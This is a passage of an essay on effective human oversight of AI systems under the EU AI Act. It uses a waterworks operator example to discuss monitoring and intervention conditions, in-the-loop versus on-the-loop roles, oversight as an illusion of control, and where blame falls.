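The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* helps to locate what is wrong at the waterworks. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention has two further preconditions:

- **Oversight capability** is whether the overseer is able to act. It covers authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with colleagues.
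- **Intervention feasibility** is whether a suitable action is available and workable in the circumstances. It depends on the effort, cost and urgency involved, and on the harm that a wrong intervention could do.

The water operator has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, but the readings are hard to find. The operator therefore becomes aware of the situation late and has barely enough time to act. More operator training would be the wrong remedy, and the provider must do most of the work to fix the problem.

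Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight needs several layers. An operator works in real time, but an engineer can retune the system after reviewing a month of pressure data, and a compliance officer can insist that this be done. These other layers matter wherever events happen too fast for the operator. The researchers tried their template for documenting these arrangements on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The trials tested whether the template was practical but did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

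The AI Act unevenly covers the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The override and stop functions give the overseer causal power, and the duties on understanding and interpretation concern knowledge. Self-control, which includes staying attentive to the task, appears mainly as awareness of automation bias. Neither article mentions the overseer's intentions, although a person who sees no point in the work may meet the other three conditions and still do it badly.

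Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, observed this problem over three months. Eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, at least five conversations a week each. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer had decided to use it to update the assistant only once. New features for filtering conversations and sharing them with other tutors made the work more engaging, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback had any effect. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and the study did not measure how many errors they missed. Still, the study suggests that the "necessary support" in Article 26 should include telling overseers what happened after they intervened.

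### In the loop and on the loop

Kevin Baum and Johann Laux object to putting all human involvement on a single scale. Faas and colleagues, who include Baum, summarise the argument as saying that being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind. A person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, such as a clerk who must approve each loan before it is granted. A person on the loop stands outside a process that runs by itself, but can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux count only the second role as oversight, so a clerk who approves every loan out of habit is part of the process but does not oversee it.

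Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the difference between them is clearest when the operator does nothing. If the operator falls asleep, a level 5 system stops for lack of approval, while a level 6 system carries on unchecked. If the waterworks required approval for every change of pump speed, a slow operator could leave firefighters without enough pressure, even though the requirement would sound like more oversight.

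Baum and Laux also distinguish overseers who judge independently from those whose judgement partly consists of what the system shows them. The water operator, looking at the system's own faulty reading, is close to the second kind.

One reply is that the two roles can be equivalent in practice, as they are in Douer and Meyer's model when the person has enough time to decide. Another is that one person can fill both, like the radiologist in Gaube and colleagues' example who uses a diagnostic system and also reports its recurring errors to the people who can fix them.

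Even if types of human oversight differ in kind, each can still vary by degree. A company can measure how often approvers catch bad proposals and how often supervisors stop bad actions in time, as long as it doesn't combine the results into one score for "human control". Baum and Laux would probably agree, since they also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

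### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), arguing that a duty of oversight can legitimise systems that people cannot correct. Gaube and colleagues cite the paper to support the claims that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability and that appointing overseers may create only an illusion of control. The stop button at the waterworks could have this effect if a provider used it to justify leaving out a relief valve. The network would then be less safe than if nobody had relied on the operator.

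Defenders of the Act can answer that oversight is only one of its safeguards. Under Article 14, oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On this reading, a provider can't use a human overseer to make up for a system that fails them.

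That answers the objection formally, but a regulator still has to decide how much risk may remain, and may accept more because somebody is watching. A stronger safeguard would be to give a provider no credit for human oversight until tests show that it works, as US nuclear regulators do with operator actions. Gaube and colleagues warn that such tests are hard to design, because compliance criteria are difficult to make concrete and standard evaluation methods may miss the organisation's influence. A timed drill at the waterworks would be fairly easy, but it would be much harder to test whether a recruiter can recognise that a hiring system is unfair.

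### Who gets the blame

M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the designers and the organisation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If a pipe bursts, for example, the easiest explanation is that the operator had a stop button and pressed it too late.

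The AI Act offers some protection against this, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer. A company that gives its operator too little support is therefore breaking the law. But the two articles don't determine whom an employer dismisses or a court holds liable. Britain goes further by giving the user-in-charge of a self-driving car immunity.

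Blanket immunity for overseers would also protect those who, like the operator in Tempe, neglect a job they could have done. The water operator has a much better defence, and the Act may help to prove it. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If these record the alarm and the displayed pressure, they would show that the operator had 90 seconds to act and an incorrect pressure reading.
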